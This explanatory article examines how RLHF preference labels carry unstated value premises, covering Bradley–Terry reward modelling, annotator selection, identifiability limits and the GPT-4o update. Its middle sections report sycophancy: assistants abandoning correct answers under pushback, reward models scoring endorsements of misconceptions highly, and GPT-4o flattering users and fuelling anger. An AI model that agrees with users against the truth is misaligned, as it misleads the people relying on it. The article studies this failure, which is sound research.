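# Recovering Unstated Value Premises from Human Preference Labels

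## What a preference label records and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, which includes much of what people ask chatbots. They collect preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, called an annotator, chose. Some annotators are hired workers, and others are ordinary users who vote for the reply they like better. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, which is all the training a model undergoes after it has learned to predict text from the web.

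A preference label records a prompt, two responses and which response the annotator preferred, but not the reason for the preference. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, point out that these reasons are usually implicit, depend on context and may conflict with one another, which makes the data hard to audit. Many thousands of these labels shape how a model answers questions about family, medicine or religion, so the model can acquire judgments about what matters that nobody stated or agreed to.

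### From a choice to a score

A language model trained only on web text, called a base model, is poor at conversation. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the name, then digressed to governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers first train such a model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to reply. Next they assemble prompts, generate two or more responses to each, and ask annotators to choose among them. They use the choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more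 likely.

The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. To train it, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between two scores. With s(A) and s(B) for the scores of responses A and B:

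P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability P that A is preferred is 50%. Solving for the difference in scores gives s(A) − s(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), so a 70% preference for A corresponds to a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. A score by itself therefore doesn't measure an amount of quality.

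Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each label it tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + exp(s(rejected) − s(chosen)))

Suppose ten annotators compare the same two responses and seven choose A. If the reward model scores A and B equally, the average loss is 0.69. Scoring A higher by 0.85 lowers the loss to 0.61, the minimum for a seven-to-three split. A difference of 2 raises it to 0.73, because the loss increases more on the three labels for B than it decreases on the seven for A. Often a pair has only one label, and the reward model has to learn the 70% from many similar pairs. Either way, the loss doesn't include the annotators' reasons, so seven votes for the kinder advice and seven votes for the tidier paragraph produce the same 0.85 difference.

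Many annotation forms ask how strongly the annotator prefers a response, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta used the strength of preference as a margin in the loss for Llama 2, then dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had dwindled. The label is also purely relative. As Lambert notes, the chosen response may be wrong, only less so than the rejected one.

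### What a value premise is

For example, a user might write that her father is frail and unsteady on his feet, and ask whether to move him into a care home. Response A stresses his independence, saying that it is his life and that he might manage at home with a handrail and a visiting carer. Response B stresses family duty, saying that his children are responsible for his safety and should act before he has a serious fall. An annotator picks A.

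Getting from the facts about two responses to the verdict that one is better requires a value premise, which is a judgment about what is good or what matters more. The premise behind preferring A might be that a frail parent's wish to run his own life matters more than his children's duty to protect him. Plenty of families would dispute that premise if they saw it written out, but the label doesn't show it.

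The choice may also not rest on a premise about autonomy at all. If A was shorter or clearer, the label fits a preference for shorter or clearer text equally well. The annotator may agree with B about duty but object to its lecturing a worried daughter, which is also a value premise, though one about how an adviser should speak. Or the annotator may believe that old people decline faster after a move, in which case the disagreement with someone who picks B could be factual. These explanations predict different choices on other pairs. For example, when the case for duty is better written, an annotator who chose A for autonomy should still pick the case for independence, while one who chose it for clarity should pick the case for duty. One label cannot distinguish these explanations, and a large collection can do so only to the extent that its pairs vary in the right ways.

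An experiment by Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives reason for caution about asking annotators to supply the reasons that a preference label omits. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus, but when shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as specific and accurate. Explanations after an unnoticed swap matched genuine ones in length and in the time they took.

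People can fluently defend a preference they did not express, so their explanations are less reliable evidence of why they chose a response. An auditor who has written reasons should treat them as more data to test. The 91% is not an error rate for the preference labels themselves, because ordinary annotation involves no swaps, and a person who misses a swap may still have had a reason for the original choice. Some participants who reported nothing wrong gave explanations that fit the response they had actually picked.

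### Where value judgments enter

Concern that preference data carries unexamined assumptions is recent. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea of measurable preference from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Bentham to modern control theory. It distinguishes assumptions that theorists stated openly from "presumptions" that practitioners simply adopted. One presumption is that choices between pairs can serve as a basis for human values. Another is that the finished model's preferences come only from the data collected for that purpose. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the method's flaws and separates those that better practice could fix from those inherent to the method. It notes that a reward model learns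 what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits them.

Value judgments enter at six points besides the annotator's own choice of response: the choice of prompts, the generation of responses, the instructions to annotators, the selection of annotators, the pooling of their labels, and the base model.

The choice of prompts determines which questions get labelled. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for the three-step recipe, OpenAI took prompts from customers of its earlier model GPT-3, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). If few customers ask about ageing parents, the model's advice on that subject will rest on what it generalised from labels on other subjects.

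The responses then limit what an annotator can express. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, no label can show whether people favour a religious one. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a marked difference of this kind between two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, even though annotators for both had the same instruction to hold conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment's responses differ in what they recommend, because a single model was instructed to write four candidates with diverse values. A dataset like PRISM might contain the care question many times without ever offering a choice between a response that favours independence and one that favours duty.

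Small changes to the wording of annotators' instructions alter their task. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts "Which best fits company policy?", which asks for the company's judgment, with "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", which asks for a report on other people's. If a guideline favours answers that leave decisions to the person concerned, response A's win in the care example may reflect a premise held by whoever wrote the guideline. Lambert and colleagues asked whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values, which can't be determined from the label alone.

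The selection of labelers matters for similar reasons. OpenAI hired about 40 labelers for InstructGPT, and Casper and colleagues note that it chose them partly for their agreement with its researchers' judgments. About half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. Such a group may give excellent labels on the clarity of a summary, but a company that screens labelers for agreement with its own researchers has already narrowed the range of answers they will give about what children owe their parents.

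Even screened annotators disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known projects, both among annotators and between annotators and researchers. Pooling combines labels from many annotators into one score or ranking, and any way of handling the remaining quarter to third of the comparisons favours some people's preferences over others'. The reward model also starts with leanings from the base model's web text, before it is trained on any labels.

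### Human labels, AI feedback and written principles

The critics of 2023 were describing a process in which people supplied most of the labels. Developers now mix human labels with AI feedback, in which a language model compares the two responses. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. Consistent bias is harder for an auditor to detect, because a bias that every label shares produces no disagreement between labels.

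The AI judge often works from a constitution, a list of written principles for judging responses. In the original version of the technique, Constitutional AI, the judge receives a prompt, two responses and one or more principles, and picks the response that fits better. A newer, related method gives the judge a rubric, a checklist for one prompt, to score answers that have no single correct form. In January 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a new constitution that explains its reasons at length, unlike the earlier list of standalone principles. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Human choices are still used as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and describes post-training as aimed at the values in the constitution.

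Outsiders do not know how much the leading developers rely on each of these sources. Written principles make some premises explicit, but they do not show which principle decided a given comparison, and an AI judge's explanation of its own choice needs checking as much as a person's does. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu reported the choice correctly but openly pressed the models to change it, most did so nearly every time.

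### Four claims an audit might make

Someone who examines a set of labels and announces that "annotators value independence" could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a feature predicts choices, for instance that responses stressing independence win more often than chance. Statistics on the labels can establish this. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasising sustainable and eco-friendly options had a predicted win rate 34 percentage points lower than others, with length held constant. Prediction is a weak claim about people, but it matters for the reward model, which can learn any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not it had anything to do with the annotators' reasons.

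The feature causes choices if adding or removing it, with everything else unchanged, would change which response wins. Correlations in the labels do not establish this. The eco-friendly responses may have lost because they strayed from the user's request, and even an annotator with strong environmental convictions could have voted against them for that reason. Researchers can test whether the feature is the cause by rewriting a response so that only that feature changes and collecting new labels.

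Even a factor proven to cause annotators' choices may not reflect a value they hold. In a classic experiment that Wu recalls, people who compared four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Position influenced their choice, but no participant mentioned it, and presumably none thought that stockings on the right were better. To claim that annotators hold a value, we need evidence that they apply it across different wordings and situations and stand by it when it is stated plainly.

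To call the value justified is to claim that a model ought to act on it, which is different from claiming that annotators hold it. Many annotators may sincerely hold a premise that is a bad guide for a model that advises strangers, and a premise may be sound even if no annotator holds it. Coyne argues that whether a premise is justified depends on what the annotators are there to do, which developers seldom say. If annotators extend the designers' judgment to new cases, the designers may freely overrule them, and a premise about independence is only as justified as the designers can show it to be. If the labels serve as evidence, their weight depends on what they are evidence of. Experience with frail patients would lend weight to a judgment about what is good for them, whereas an estimate of what the public thinks needs a representative sample. If annotators have authority to decide, like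 a small legislature, they need to be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer must have agreed to be bound by their decisions. A team of 40 hired partly for agreeing with the company's researchers could be well suited to extending the designers' judgment, but it has a poor claim to decide for the public what children owe their parents.

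## How an unexamined premise reaches a deployed model

Preference labels can teach a model a premise that its developer has rejected in writing. The best-documented case is the premise that a good answer agrees with the person asking. A model that learns this premise may endorse a user's mistaken belief or abandon a correct answer when the user objects, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. They have measured the bias toward agreement in preference labels, reward models and finished language models, so this premise is easier than most to trace from annotator to user.

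### Agreement in the labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first documented sycophancy in five assistants of the time. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had been trained partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference labels.

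They drew 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices by Anthropic's crowd workers. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on about two dozen features, including which was more truthful, more empathetic, funnier, more assertive, or closer to the beliefs that the user had stated or implied. A feature f got the value +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then estimated a weight w for each feature from the crowd workers' choices:

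P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ...)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in scores split into named parts. The estimation started by assuming that each feature probably mattered little and was as likely to hurt a response as to help it.

The named features predicted the crowd workers' choices 71.3% of the time on pairs held back from the fitting, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability that a response would be chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though assertiveness was more predictive in some variations of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. The crowd workers therefore favoured both agreement and truth, but an answer can't always offer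 both when the user is mistaken.

A regression of this kind shows only that a feature predicts choices, which is the most modest claim an audit might make. It also doesn't separate appropriate agreement with a user who is right from agreement with a user who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid, then rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, with the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of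 the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

Much of this was agreement with people who were right. For valid factual claims, annotators favoured the more agreeable answer by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed on invalid claims about morals or personal relationships. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's crowd workers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. "Annotators reward agreement" is therefore too broad a premise to recover from these labels. A more accurate premise would have to specify the annotators, the kind of claim and the instructions.

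### Agreement in the reward model

A reward model could in principle learn to reward agreement only when the user is right. Tests on false beliefs show that it often learns to reward agreement more broadly.

Sharma and colleagues examined Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains, and compared the model's scores for a persuasive answer endorsing each misconception with its scores for truthful answers. The persuasive answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually outscored the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for agreement was probably a preference for answers that give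 reasons. The persuasive answers were also hard to beat because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

Reward models have improved since, but the problem remains. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader of a standard ranking. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, which ruled out ignorance as the cause of later errors. When they then added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Three of the five came from the same training pipeline but started from different base models, and their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. Some of that spread may arise because the filter left each model with its own set of questions, but the spread suggests that an auditor cannot predict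 from the labels alone how strongly a reward model will favour agreement with the user.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured the same pull prompt by prompt in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For each question in which a user hinted at a false belief, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

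### How training enlarges a small tilt

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference among crowd workers, such as favouring agreement 55 times in 100, into a model that nearly always agrees.

Besides rewarding high scores, developers penalise the language model for moving away from the starting model, so that it doesn't abandon sensible language in pursuit of reward. The standard objective is the average score minus β times the distance from the starting model, where β is the weight of the penalty and the distance is a statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At the best trade-off, there is nothing to gain by shifting a little more probability from response B to response A. The gain in score, s(A) − s(B), then exactly equals the added penalty, which is β times the change in the logarithm of the odds. Rearranging gives:

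new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((s(A) − s(B)) / β)

(Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the inverse of this weight, so in their version a larger β means more change.)

Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer an agreeing response A to an otherwise equally good correcting response B. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.05, the exponent is about 4, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 55. The table shows the effect for several penalty weights and two starting rates of agreement, 50% and 10%.

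| Penalty weight β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

At β = 1, a model with no leaning of its own would agree exactly as often as the annotators did. A smaller β exaggerates their preference because the calculation raises the odds in the labels to the power 1/β. At β = 0.05, it raises 55/45 to the twentieth power, so the model would agree with almost everyone, even though an annotation team could reasonably call its 55% nearly neutral.

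The same arithmetic can favour the accurate response. If accuracy were worth 0.4 in score, which corresponds to a 60/40 preference, and agreement 0.2, the correcting response would lead by 0.2 and training would multiply its odds about 55-fold. The effect depends on the net difference in score on a given prompt. Shapira and colleagues tested this by generating several responses to each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest, which is simpler than training against the reward model. As they chose from more candidates, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others.

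This helps explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues reported three years earlier. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But these answers were still more sycophantic than those the same reward model picked when the researchers put an explicit request for truthfulness before each conversation. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased, including feedback slanted toward the user's stated tastes.

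Real training only approximates the formula, which assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and an optimiser that reaches the exact best trade-off. Developers have limited data and computing power. The formula also compares two single responses, but a model can agree or disagree in many different wordings. Across whole groups of responses, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones, so strong training may encourage agreement even where the average score favours correction. Agreement may also stay uncommon if the starting model almost never agrees with a falsehood. If it does so once in a thousand answers, the 55-fold increase brings the rate to about 5%.

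Shapira and colleagues' analysis also implies that an auditor who counts how often agreement wins can get the direction of a reward model's bias wrong. Suppose there are ten pairs, each with one agreeing and one correcting response. Labellers prefer the agreeing response 55 to 45 on nine pairs and the correcting response 90 to 10 on the tenth. The nine narrow wins add about 1.8 to agreement's total score, measured in log-odds, and the one heavy loss subtracts 2.2, so the reward model would on average slightly favour correction. An audit that aims to predict the effect of training should therefore average the log-odds of the preferences rather than count wins.

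### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. By 27 April the company knew something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

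OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are not strictly preference labels, since the user rates one answer rather than choosing between two, but they also record a verdict without a reason. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that the memories ChatGPT stores about users sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

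A modest change in weights could do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal favours correction by 0.1 and the thumbs ratings favour agreement by 0.3. If the thumbs ratings make up a tenth of the total, correction leads by 0.06. If they make up three tenths, agreement leads by 0.02, and training would amplify agreement despite the small lead. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

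OpenAI tested the new model extensively before release, and the results were mostly favourable. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it, and the testers had not been asked to look for it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The live comparison was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied on the same sort of user approval as the new reward signal. If people enjoy being agreed with, they will approve of a more agreeable model both in training and in the test.

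The premise also contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written statement of how its models should behave, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time. Staff had internalised the document and the company used it in training, but OpenAI had no test for whether the reward signals were encouraging sycophancy.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let personality and behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. For GPT-5, OpenAI also scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in *GPT-5s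 Are Alive*, a review on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI thus added its own premise to the reward to counteract one that users had introduced without realising it.

### Other sources of agreement

Sycophancy can arise before a model is trained on human preferences, so human approval does not explain all of it, despite the GPT-4o episode. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, and validates people who ask for personal advice. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points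 on average, and lowered it in four others.

Even so, the preferred responses in all three preference datasets leaned further toward sycophancy than the rejected ones, as measured by the models' internal representations. This tilt made little consistent difference in these models. Much of the imitation data also came from larger commercial models that had undergone preference training, so some of the agreement may have originated in the labels used to train those models. Auditors therefore cannot conclude that the labels caused a premise just because it appears in both the labels and the finished model. Comparing the model before and after preference training gives much better evidence.

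Agreement can also enter through AI feedback, without human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that applied a rubric for either a value or its opposite. The models trained for the values agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts, by 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and 3 points after a thousand. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and a random set produced effects in both directions. The experiment shows that an innocent-sounding principle can bring in the premise, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

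Some apparent deference to users may have nothing to do with pleasing them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also revise their answers toward claims attributed to other sources, and that when the user and an outside source support different wrong answers, models more often follow the outside source. On factual questions, a model may therefore be giving too much weight to whatever appears in its prompt, and it would be a mistake to attribute that to a value premise about agreement.

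### Mistakes and values

A more basic objection to treating agreement as a recovered premise is that annotators who reward it may just be making mistakes. Suppose the daughter with the frail father writes that old people always die within a year of entering a care home, and asks how to persuade her brother to keep him at home. Response A accepts the claim and helps. Response B tells her that it is false. One annotator believes the claim too, and picks A as the more accurate answer. Another knows the claim is false, but picks A because he thinks a frightened daughter needs support more than correction. Only the second annotator holds something like the premise that a good answer agrees with the person asking.

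The reward model learns the same thing from both, because its loss does not depend on an annotator's reasons. The language model trained on its scores would be equally agreeable either way, so the objection does not change predictions of the deployed model's behavior.

The difference between the two annotators matters for the remedy because they would choose differently on other pairs. The first would choose the correction whenever she recognised the user's error, while the second might choose support even when the error was obvious. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers, who judged the misconceptions without internet access, were more like the first annotator. On the whole they preferred the correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. Better sources, more time or expert annotators should help with errors like these. Having someone other than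 the prompt's writer judge the answers might also help, since people tend to believe the misconceptions in their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when prompt writers label the answers, but they have not tested this.

None of this would change the second annotator's label, because she already knows the facts. The developer has to decide whether the model should act on her premise, and for which questions. Simply penalising agreement would be crude. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove it from reward models by deleting a single direction in their internal representations, they could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A developer who gave annotators the authority to decide how the model should treat people could still discard the first annotator's label as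 a factual error, but would need a reason to overrule the second.

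## What choices alone can and cannot reveal

A developer who wants to discard only the mistaken annotator's label can't tell from this pair which one it is, because both annotators gave the same label. Collecting more labels doesn't always help, because two different explanations of how annotators behave can predict the same choices. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. No method can recover an unidentified quantity without an added assumption, so an auditor needs to know which quantities a dataset identifies before choosing a method.

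### Values and the way people act on them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the most general limit. A person's choices depend on what she wants and on how she gets from wants to actions, with whatever skill, haste and bias that involves. Armstrong and Mindermann represent the wants as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. They call the other part a planner. It takes a reward function and produces a policy, which is a complete account of what the person would do in every situation:

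planner(reward function) = policy

Watching a person's choices reveals at most their policy. Even if an observer knows that policy perfectly, every reward function is still possible, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always produces that policy.

The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify what a person wants. It measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits the behaviour also generates the policy in one short step, by running the planner on the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few lines of code can also turn the policy into absurd explanations, which are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be: the person wants nothing and acts by rote, she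 wants only to do at each moment exactly what she does, or she detests everything she does and always chooses what she likes least.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to state how strong this effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

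We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a set of values from its opposite. If we reverse every value in a sensible explanation and also reverse the planner, so that it seeks the worst outcome instead of the best, the explanation predicts the same labels and its program is only a few symbols longer. In the care example, an annotator who values independence and chooses sensibly gives the same labels as one who values duty and always picks the response she thinks is worse.

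The results about absurd and reversed explanations are theorems, provided the programming language is reasonable. They could fail in a language designed to make the sensible explanation very short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and support this with evidence about how complicated human bias is and how much people differ in judging what is rational.

They also reply to their own argument by pointing out that people judge one another's wants every day and often agree. Since the theorems apply to human observers too, people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, combined with enough data, could resolve the remaining ambiguity. The Bradley–Terry model already contains one, which is that annotators are more likely to choose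 a response the more they value it. This rules out the reversed annotator, but it works badly when errors are systematic. If annotators tend to pick longer answers when they are tired, for example, the model will treat length as something they value.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help as well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand and calls while Bob is betting with great confidence. She may want the money and think she will probably win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he will win because he seems confident. Her call is consistent with both explanations. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would still have to interpret each part of the procedure correctly.

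The reversed annotator should not worry an auditor much, since few people would object to assuming that annotators don't consistently choose against their own values. Less extreme assumptions are more worth arguing about. An annotator who picks the longer response may value thoroughness, or may be skimming and take length as a sign of quality. Labels collected under the same conditions fit both explanations. An auditor who reports a value assumes that the annotator would stand by the choice after a careful reading, and one who reports a bias assumes the opposite. The audit report should state which assumption was made so that others can dispute it.

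### What comparisons do establish

Preference labels make it easier to learn what people choose than why they choose it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the labels directly encode one quantity, the probability that a label favours one response over the other, for each prompt and pair of responses that annotators compared. For the care question, this might be 70% for A. This probability doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model or any other theory of how people choose. It also doesn't measure how much the choice matters to anyone, so it can't by itself reveal which response would benefit annotators more on average.

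A reward model gives every response a score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores can reproduce the preference percentages only if the odds multiply. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the odds of A over C should be 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, which is about 84%. If only 60% prefer A to C, no set of scores can reproduce all three figures. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the odds will multiply this way if the winning and losing responses to a prompt are independent draws, as when a developer pairs answers from a good generator with answers from a separate bad one. With ordinary human labels, the odds are not guaranteed to multiply.

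Training produces scores even when the preference percentages don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that with unlimited data these scores are the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the true percentages, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. The weighting can change which response scores highest. Suppose that 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, which can happen if different people rank the three differently. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal. If they compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the fitted model predicts that 59% prefer A to B, close to the true 60%, but that only 46% prefer C to A, when 60% actually do. Response A now has the highest score, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. An auditor should therefore check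 how often each kind of comparison occurs before interpreting a high score as a widely shared value.

### Three ways to reach 70%

Even an accurate 70% can mean very different things. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies anonymous forced choice, in which annotators must pick one response and the data don't show whether two labels on the same pair came from the same person. Many preference datasets have roughly this form.

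For a given pair, they describe each annotator by a leaning, which is her chance of really favouring A minus her chance of really favouring B. It runs from +1 for someone who always favours A to −1 for someone who always favours B. She may also have some chance of favouring neither, in which case she guesses by tossing a fair coin. Three quantities then summarise the annotators:

- The average direction, μ, is the mean leaning.
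- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the leanings across annotators. It is zero if everyone leans the same way to the same degree, however erratic each person is.
- The share with no real preference, α, is the average chance of favouring neither response.

The share of labels for A is (1 + μ)/2, so 70% means that μ is 0.4. Unlimited labels identify μ but only set limits on the other two:

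α ≤ 1 − |μ|  and  τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

When μ is 0.4, between 0% and 60% of the answers could be guesses. If none are guesses, persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within the limits fits the labels equally well.

Three groups of annotators can each choose A 70% of the time on average. In the first group, the fickle annotators, each person has a 70% chance of choosing A every time. In the second, the fixed camps, 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B. In the third, the guessers, 40% always choose A, and the other 60% have no preference and toss a coin.

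| | Fickle annotators | Fixed camps | Guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Persistent disagreement τ | 0 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| No real preference α | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Two annotators disagree | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| One annotator, asked twice, disagrees with herself | 42% | 0% | 30% |
| Answers if "I cannot say" is allowed | 70% A, 30% B | 70% A, 30% B | 40% A, 60% cannot say |

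In every group, the probability that two different annotators disagree, with one picking A and the other B, is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The rate at which annotators agree, a common measure of annotation quality, is therefore the same for all the groups. Yet a developer might reasonably treat them differently, by averaging out the fickle annotators' inconsistency, giving each fixed camp a different answer, and asking the guessers a better question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that for any two groups with the same forced-choice percentages, every statistical test that uses those labels alone to distinguish them will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

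The ambiguity shrinks as a vote becomes more lopsided. When 95% of votes are for A, at most 10% of answers can be guesses, and persistent disagreement can't exceed 0.19. Auditors are least certain about contested questions, where value premises are most likely to matter.

### Repeat questions and an "I cannot say" option

Asking the same annotator again reveals persistent disagreement through a simple identity:

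disagreement between two annotators − disagreement of one annotator with herself = τ / 2

The gap is 42 points for the fixed camps, which gives a τ of 0.84. It is 12 points for the guessers, which gives 0.24, and zero for the fickle annotators. Repeats usually can't show why a person wavers. The guessers' 30% would be the same if the undecided 60% formed a definite preference each time but changed their minds from day to day. The fixed camps are an exception because they never waver, which rules out guessing.

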